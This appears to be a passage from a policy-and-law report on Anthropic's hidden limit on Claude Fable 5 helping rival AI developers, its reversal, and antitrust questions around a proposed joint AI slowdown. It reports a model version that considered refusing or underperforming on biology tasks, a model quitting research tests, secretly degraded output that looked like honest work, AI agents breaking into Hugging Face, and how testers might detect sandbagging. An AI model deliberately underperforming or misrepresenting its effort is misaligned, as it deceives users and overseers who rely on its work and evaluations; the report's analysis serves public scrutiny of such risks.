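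Anthropic named two dangers, and how damaging this is depends on which one it had in mind. One was "accelerating the overall pace of AI development". Anthropic's own research adds to that danger at least as much as anyone else's, because Anthropic had the stronger model and was already near the front of the field. A company mainly worried about the overall pace would have limited its own use of the model too.

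The other danger was that less careful developers would catch up. If Anthropic's safeguards are better than theirs, it makes sense to help its own researchers and not its rivals', and if Anthropic alone had given up the full model, it would only have reduced its lead over the developers it fears. But a company that just wanted to stay ahead would have written the same exemption. Section 1.5 didn't offer the full model to developers that proved their safeguards were as good as Anthropic's, or limit Anthropic's own use until outsiders had checked that its safeguards were adequate. Either step could have shown whether the exemption was meant to reduce danger or to keep Anthropic ahead.

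### The reversal

Anthropic backed down on 10 June, the day after the release. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right," a spokesperson told Fortune. The company promised that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8, as requests flagged for hacking and biology did, and it published a revised system card on 11 June. In Claude's own apps, Opus now answers flagged requests and users are notified. A developer using the API gets a refusal with a reason, and can choose to have Opus answer instead.

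The hidden version could have been in use for three days at most, because the government's order took Fable offline on 12 June, so it had almost no effect on competition. The episode is more useful as evidence of what Anthropic was prepared to do.

Anthropic dropped the secrecy but kept the limit. The revised section 1.5 has the same reasons, the same three examples of forbidden work and the same reference to customers who violate Anthropic's terms. Anthropic removed the 0.03% estimate and the sentence about recent models accelerating their own development, and wrote instead that the classifiers should not affect the vast majority of AI research. A heading elsewhere in the card refers to the earlier version as "our competitive use safeguards". That is an awkward name for a measure the company justified on safety grounds, though it could just mean safeguards against uses that compete with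 Anthropic, which the terms forbid.

Anthropic warned that, with the visible version, users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. This had already happened to one reader of the LessWrong analysis, who was moved to Opus 4.8 while checking some doubtful mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The reader said Opus's work was so good that only the notice revealed the switch. This suggests that the limit did little harm to an honest user in that case, and that users would rarely have noticed the hidden version.

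*Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that outside testers using Claude Code still had to search a separate log to find out which model had done the work, because Claude Code recorded each switch there and not in the answer. Testers using the API could count a refusal as a failure or let Opus try the task. For example, if Fable solves 80% of the tasks it attempts, its classifiers block 5% of all tasks, and Opus solves 60% of the blocked ones, then Fable's score is 80% if the tester leaves out the blocked tasks, 76% if they count as failures, and 79% if Opus attempts them. These differences are small, and the tester can report all three scores, whereas under the hidden policy the tester would have had only one score and no way to correct it.

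In a note added to his Interconnects article, Lambert praised Anthropic's quick reversal but thought it did not fully restore trust. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but wanted the company to drop this category of refusals entirely.

### The right to limit one's own product

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defended the limit itself in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He thought Anthropic had fully legitimate reasons not to want other companies building frontier models with Fable, even if some were competitive. In his view, the serious mistake was hiding the limit, and Anthropic fixed that within 48 hours.

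American antitrust law probably allows Anthropic to limit how much Claude Fable 5 helps competitors build rival models. Under *Colgate*, Anthropic can probably refuse to supply a competitor altogether, so it should also be able to sell that competitor a less helpful product. Anthropic made this decision alone, and developers who disliked it could buy from OpenAI or Google. The answer might change if several leading developers agreed to impose the same limit.

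The secrecy raised a separate legal problem, because American consumer-protection law bars companies from deceiving customers in ways that affect what they buy. Anthropic was charging for Fable while delivering something less. It could have argued that the system card disclosed the limit. A regulator might have answered that far more customers would read the launch post, where Anthropic promised to tell users about every fallback and never mentioned this limit.

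Mowshowitz's defence shows that Anthropic did not need a safety reason to limit its product. But Anthropic gave one in a document meant to describe the dangers of its models, and people who rely on such documents need to know when a safeguard also serves a commercial purpose. If Anthropic had openly stated both motives, the policy would have been easier to defend and less useful to those who, like Ball, saw it as support for the charge that safety is a cover for monopoly.

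### Suspicion after the reversal

Once a company has admitted to secretly weakening its model, customers have reason to wonder whether any bad answer was deliberate. Kowalski (2026) reported in *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* that Anthropic was still denying in late November that it trains Claude to sabotage people's work. Citing the Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 system card, Kowalski also reported that Mythos 5.2 had quit without running an experiment in 63% of one set of research tests.

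That figure is weak evidence of sabotage. A model might quit because it can't do the task, wrongly concludes that it's impossible, or has been trained in a way that makes it unwilling to help. Only the last would resemble the June policy, and even then a researcher can easily see that the model ran no experiment. The hidden limit was more troubling because it produced work that looked like an honest attempt.

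Models may also underperform without anyone intending it. Anthropic reported in June that, on a small fraction of biology tasks, a version of Mythos 5 without the usual training against harmful requests considered refusing or underperforming. Anthropic judged that this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

Outsiders can look for hidden underperformance by giving a model pairs of equally difficult programming tasks, one of which involves training a language model. If the model solves 70% of the ordinary tasks but only 50% of the training tasks, 200 tasks of each kind are enough to make chance a very unlikely explanation. Detecting a drop from 70% to 67% would take about 1,900 of each kind, so a developer that weakened its model only slightly could escape all but the largest tests. Testers would also have to establish that the two sets were equally difficult, which is hard for research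 at the frontier.

METR is better placed than most to run such tests, but it depends on developers for access. METR (2026) reports that it had ten business days of API access to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release in September, and that it used five tasks. Anthropic did not pay for the evaluation, but it could review and edit METR's summary, which METR then approved. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and stated that its summary did not assess whether the model had particular alignment properties. A favourable result would therefore not have ruled out sandbagging. If a model held back on AI research, METR would also underestimate how much it could accelerate that research, and Anthropic cited the danger of such acceleration to justify the limit.

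The same concern about helping rivals now limits what the public can learn about Anthropic. METR had access to the company's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. This may well be true, since a competitor would value details of how a leading laboratory uses AI in its research. But outsiders would also need those details to judge whether Anthropic is right to keep its strongest research tools to itself.

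## The 2026 proposal for a joint slowdown and an antitrust exemption

Anthropic acted alone when it limited what Fable could do for competitors. In 2026 it also proposed that the leading developers slow down together, which American antitrust law may forbid. Supporters of a joint slowdown thought AI was improving faster than anyone could make it safe. Critics thought the market leaders were asking permission to form a cartel, a group of competitors that agree to restrict output or keep prices high.

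### From a conditional pause to a speed limit

In June the Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic, published an essay on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds its own successors. The institute judged that AI could not yet do this without people but was speeding up AI development alarmingly. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Anthropic saw little use in pausing alone, because that "would change who the front-runner is" and might let the least cautious developers catch up. A credible pause would need laboratories in several countries, a way to check that each had stopped, and rules on what starts and ends the pause and who decides.

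In July, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, backed a bill to let AI laboratories share information about threats without antitrust liability, as Mills (2026) reported in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*. This was a much smaller request than an exemption for a joint slowdown, because a laboratory can warn its competitors about a new kind of attack without anyone agreeing to build less.

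On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which he gave two reasons for slowing down. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing drastically faster because it was helping to build the next generation of models. He was also alarmed by the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm, no better behaved, could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed three steps:

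1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety commitments and report incidents.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step and called on governments to require it of other frontier companies. Amodei wrote that parts of the second step would be "legally challenging" and need government support. He wanted to ensure that companies took enough time to make their models safe, without halting training. In a post the previous month, he had said that Anthropic wanted to limit the pace of the very best models "while not constraining those who are catching up".

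Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, according to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Mills reported that OpenAI called on 21 September for US-led international technical standards for frontier AI. Such standards, if governments adopted them, would bind developers that had no part in writing them.

Amodei moved further towards legislation in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement and control the pace of frontier development more generally. Parekh (2026) reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of the speed limit to itself. Unlike a pact, a law would also bind companies that did not want to join.

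On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. The Next Web described the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty about the next token is, on average, equivalent to a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

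Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought that using it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. The choice of measure also affects competition, because a limit based on any single measure is loosest for developers whose models are strong in ways it misses.

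### Why the law distrusts an agreement to do less

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, as illegal "per se", whatever the justification. If all the bakeries in a town agree to bake 20% fewer loaves, the price of bread rises just as it would if they had agreed to raise it. Developers that agreed to delay releasing better models would also be limiting what customers could buy, and Felstead warns that a court might treat a joint pause as illegal per se.

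A good purpose may not make the agreement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, so the engineers could not ask a court to decide otherwise for their profession.

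Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because its worst harms would fall mostly on people who had no part in any transaction. A collapsing bridge can also kill people who never hired an engineer, so anyone making this argument would have to rely on the scale of the danger from AI.

A company that slows down by itself is much safer legally, because section 1 applies only to agreements. Anthropic needed no permission to hold back Claude Mythos Preview in April. If OpenAI had seen this and independently decided to delay one of its own models, there would still have been no agreement. The risk begins when companies exchange promises, and each slows down because the others have promised to. Anthropic's June offer depended on that kind of assurance.

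The researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have designed a pausing scheme in which evaluators test frontier models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it, and the other developers, once notified, stop work on similar models. They resume when the danger has been investigated and reduced to a defined level. Felstead sees little legal risk if each company decides for itself whether to pause, and a great deal if they sign a contract to pause together. The risk falls in between if each company hires the same auditor, since one company's failed test still stops another's product.

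Commitments, notices, inspections and penalties for cheating make a pause more likely to hold, but a plaintiff would also use them to prove that an illegal agreement existed.

### The right to ask for a law

Competitors may nevertheless jointly ask the government for a rule that would slow them all down. The Noerr–Pennington doctrine, named after two US Supreme Court cases, protects such lobbying from antitrust liability. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), a group of railroads had campaigned for laws that would hurt trucking companies. The Court held that the Sherman Act did not forbid the campaign, even if the railroads meant to destroy their competitors, because a government needs people to be free to tell it what they want. *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) confirmed that the protection covers joint lobbying of executive officials. The doctrine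 does not cover shams, such as baseless legal filings meant only to tie a competitor up in proceedings.

Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore lobby Congress together for a speed limit on every frontier developer, even if they secretly wanted only to slow down Meta. If Congress passed it, companies that obeyed would not be conspiring. Felstead calls a statute the cleanest solution, though in June he thought it the least likely in the near term.

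The doctrine protects the request, but not an agreement that the companies carry out themselves. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington, DC, agreed to take no new cases until the city raised their fees. They were free to lobby for better pay, but the Court held that their boycott was illegal. Similarly, the doctrine would protect AI developers' letters asking Congress for a pacing law, but not a joint pause in releasing models until Congress passed one.

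Private standard-setting can also fall outside the doctrine. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a private association's meeting with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of its model code. Many governments routinely adopted the code as law, but the Supreme Court still refused to protect the steel makers, who had an economic incentive to exclude plastic. The technical standards OpenAI proposed could raise the same problem if AI companies wrote them in a private body and outvoted a competitor with a different kind of model.

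### "Deeply suspicious"

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust enforcers, said on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, described this as the first public indication of the administration's view, though Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

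The administration was blunter later, calling the companies' bid for an exemption "moat-digging", business slang for building protection from competition, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. In September, Amodei had written only that certain safety conversations would need a narrow waiver. Either the companies asked for more in private than he had in public, or some of them wanted more than he did.

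Ferguson had good reason to worry about the combination, because it would let the leaders settle on a comfortable pace among themselves and have the government impose it on everyone else. With only an exemption, they could slow down together, but an outsider might overtake them. If there were only regulation, they would have to keep competing within the rules.

But a company that was simply afraid of AI might also want both, because an exemption could come into force sooner than a full regulatory system. The terms of the request would help distinguish the two motives. A company that wanted a stopgap should accept an exemption that ends when a pacing law takes effect, while a would-be cartel would try to keep the exemption after that.

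Some critics came from the other side of politics. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption "a ruse" but proposed a way to structure safety talks. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor as FTC chair, dismissed a "constitution" that AI leaders had signed to police themselves. She called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure", according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

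In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. It had just had two consecutive profitable quarters and was preparing to go public. Neither the enforcers nor Karpf had a competing model to sell, unlike several of those who accused incumbents of regulatory capture in 2023, so their doubts are hard to dismiss as commercial self-interest.

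Others doubted that the companies could form a cartel even if they wanted one. Hoffman (2026), in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, compared the idea to OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries that limits production to support prices. She noted that Mark Zuckerberg did not want to take part and that technology executives seem incurably competitive. According to Karpf, however, Musk responded favourably to Amodei's proposal.

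### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a federal court in northern California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, in violation of section 1. They want an injunction and treble damages (three times any loss they prove), and seek to represent other users in a class action.

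The complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* treats Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's response as an acceptance. It contains no leaked emails or secret witnesses, according to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. Two days after Amodei wrote that a waiver would be necessary for some conversations, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the companies knew they were taking an antitrust risk and went ahead.

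Altman's promise to admit evaluators is weak evidence of an illegal agreement, because a company can admit them without making fewer or worse models. His refusal to wait for an exemption is more damaging, but he could have meant forms of cooperation that don't need one. Lehane's statement probably matters most. If the companies spent those weeks comparing safety tests, they have a good defence, but if they discussed how long to delay their next models, the plaintiffs have a case. The complaint cites only public statements and press reports, so the plaintiffs would need internal documents to find out what the companies discussed.

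Amodei's call for a waiver is a poor basis for liability. The Noerr–Pennington doctrine protects requests to the government, although a court may sometimes consider such a request as evidence of purpose. Companies would have little reason to consult officials if asking were treated as an admission of wrongdoing. The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and they may not need to, because the engineers lost in 1978 even though their concerns were sincere.

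The plaintiffs will also struggle to show that they lost anything. METR's November measurements showed AI's abilities still growing rapidly, so any slowdown was hard to see. When Kaplan replied to OpenAI in December, the two companies were still arguing about what to measure. They could have agreed in principle before settling the details, but their disagreement fits better with negotiations than with a working pact. The court does not seem to have ruled in the case by early December.

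### Proposals for a narrow exemption

The law can also discourage cooperation that would be legal. Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter joint safety testing and information sharing even when they are clearly beneficial. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models they had already released, and Felstead suggests that antitrust fears may have been the reason. If so, those fears prevented tests of unreleased models, which would have been the most useful because a developer can still fix a model before release.

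He does not want a general exemption for AI companies. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026), he proposes four narrower remedies:

- Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which ensures that courts judge qualifying joint research by the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss. It excludes agreements to restrict output, so Congress would have to add an exception for restrictions that demonstrably reduce a risk.
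- Congress could copy the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats for security purposes.
- The Justice Department and the FTC could reissue their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024, and add safe harbours for safety research. Ferguson voted against the withdrawal.
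- Laboratories could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which it says how it would apply antitrust law to a specific plan.

Only the first remedy would clearly protect an agreement to slow down. The second resembles the Banks–Schiff bill and would cover warnings but not delays. Guidelines and review letters are quicker because they need no vote in Congress, but they mainly describe what federal enforcers intend to do. Private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still sue, so even a favourable letter would not have prevented *Buist*. The two agencies have since opened a public inquiry into new guidelines, and several respondents asked them to protect safety work.

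These remedies address the suspicion that the companies want an exemption without limits. If their concern is safety, they should be willing to accept a temporary exemption that covers a specific danger and is subject to official review. Felstead suggests nearly the same conditions for the amended research law, which would allow restrictions only through a "transparent, time-limited, and reviewable process".

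### Who gains from going slower

Market leaders could profit from a slowdown even if it did nothing for safety. Suppose two leading developers each spend $20 billion a year on new models, largely to keep up with each other. If both cut this to $12 billion, each saves $8 billion and neither falls behind the other. Their customers wait longer for better models but have no alternative supplier.

That last condition fails if another developer keeps going at full speed. If the leaders had a four-month lead, in line with Nathan Lambert's July estimate for open models, and halved their pace, they would make four months' worth of progress in eight months. The outsider would make eight months' worth and catch up. From then on the outsider would set the frontier, which would arrive four months later than it would have without the pact. If the leaders stopped completely, the outsider would catch up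 after four months, and the delay would again be four months.

A pact can delay the frontier only by the length of its members' lead, however much they slow down, unless it also slows outsiders. Some outsiders would slow down anyway because they learn from or copy the leaders' models, but probably not by enough. Amodei hoped to gain "an extra year or two" for making models safe, which is several times the lead in this example. If chip shortages held the outsider to 60% of its normal pace, the delay would reach 12 months by month 20.

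A slowdown therefore needs a way to restrain companies that have not agreed to it. Amodei proposes legislation for American companies and, for Chinese ones, international coordination while "holding the line on export controls". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists three bills on chips that he supports. Action against distillation would also make it harder for outsiders to follow the leaders cheaply. Anthropic had argued for most of these measures before it proposed a joint slowdown, but they become much more valuable to the members of a pact.

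If Meta declined to join and Congress imposed the members' limit on the pace of AI development on it anyway, Meta would lose its chance to overtake them. A competition lawyer would call this exclusion because the leaders would have used the state to protect their position, while someone who fears a catastrophe would call it enforcement because Congress would have stopped the least careful developer from making everyone else's restraint pointless.

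Amodei argued in August that pacing would hurt the business interests of the frontier laboratories and help challengers, including open-weight developers. This is plausible if the limits leave followers free to catch up. Suppose being ahead earns each leader an extra $12 billion a year in profit, and slowing down saves it $8 billion a year. A leader that slows down and loses its lead is $4 billion a year worse off. If the rules also hold back followers, it keeps its lead and is $8 billion a year better off. Because $12 billion a year for each leader depends on how the rules treat followers, that part of any proposal deserves the closest reading.

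Even Amodei's version would limit how far challengers could advance. They could catch up with Anthropic, but once they had one of the best models, the limits would presumably apply to them too. A company with a better product might accept that, but a newcomer that could only win customers from an established company by getting far ahead of it would not.

### Telling enforcement from exclusion

The design of a pact could show whether it serves safety or protects its members from competition. Membership should be open to any developer on the same terms, including small and foreign ones, and the obligations should depend on what a model can do. A pact that admits only companies its founders approve of looks like a way to exclude rivals. Rules for outsiders should also depend on capability, so that enforcement falls on companies whose models have reached the dangerous level. Slowing a company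 whose models are well below that level does little for safety and protects the members from competition.

People outside the industry should decide whether a model has failed, whether a member has kept its promise and when work can resume. If the members' executives decide, they could claim a danger whenever a delay would benefit them. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. This is a reasonable start, but an evaluator that depends on a company for access may hesitate to offend it. Legislation could fix this by giving evaluators a legal right of access. It should also let them inspect every member, since a company that cheats gains most when the others keep their promises.

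Each pause should have an expiry date, after which the members may resume unless the evaluators show that the danger remains. A safety pause should end when the problem is solved, but a cartel would benefit from prolonging it. The members could also commit to funding safety research with some of the money they save. Amodei insists that companies must use the extra time wisely, and this commitment would let outsiders check that they do.

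The members should not exchange prices, customer lists or product plans, which they don't need to compare dangers. Release dates are harder to keep secret. If one developer's model fails a test and the others receive a notice, they learn that a competing product will be late. The evaluators could describe the danger without naming the developer, but with only four members, the others might guess which one it was.

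An official or an independent antitrust lawyer could attend the meetings and publish a record of the subjects discussed. OpenAI confirmed its work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind only after several weeks. A public record of those weeks would have made it much easier to judge whether *Buist* has any merit.
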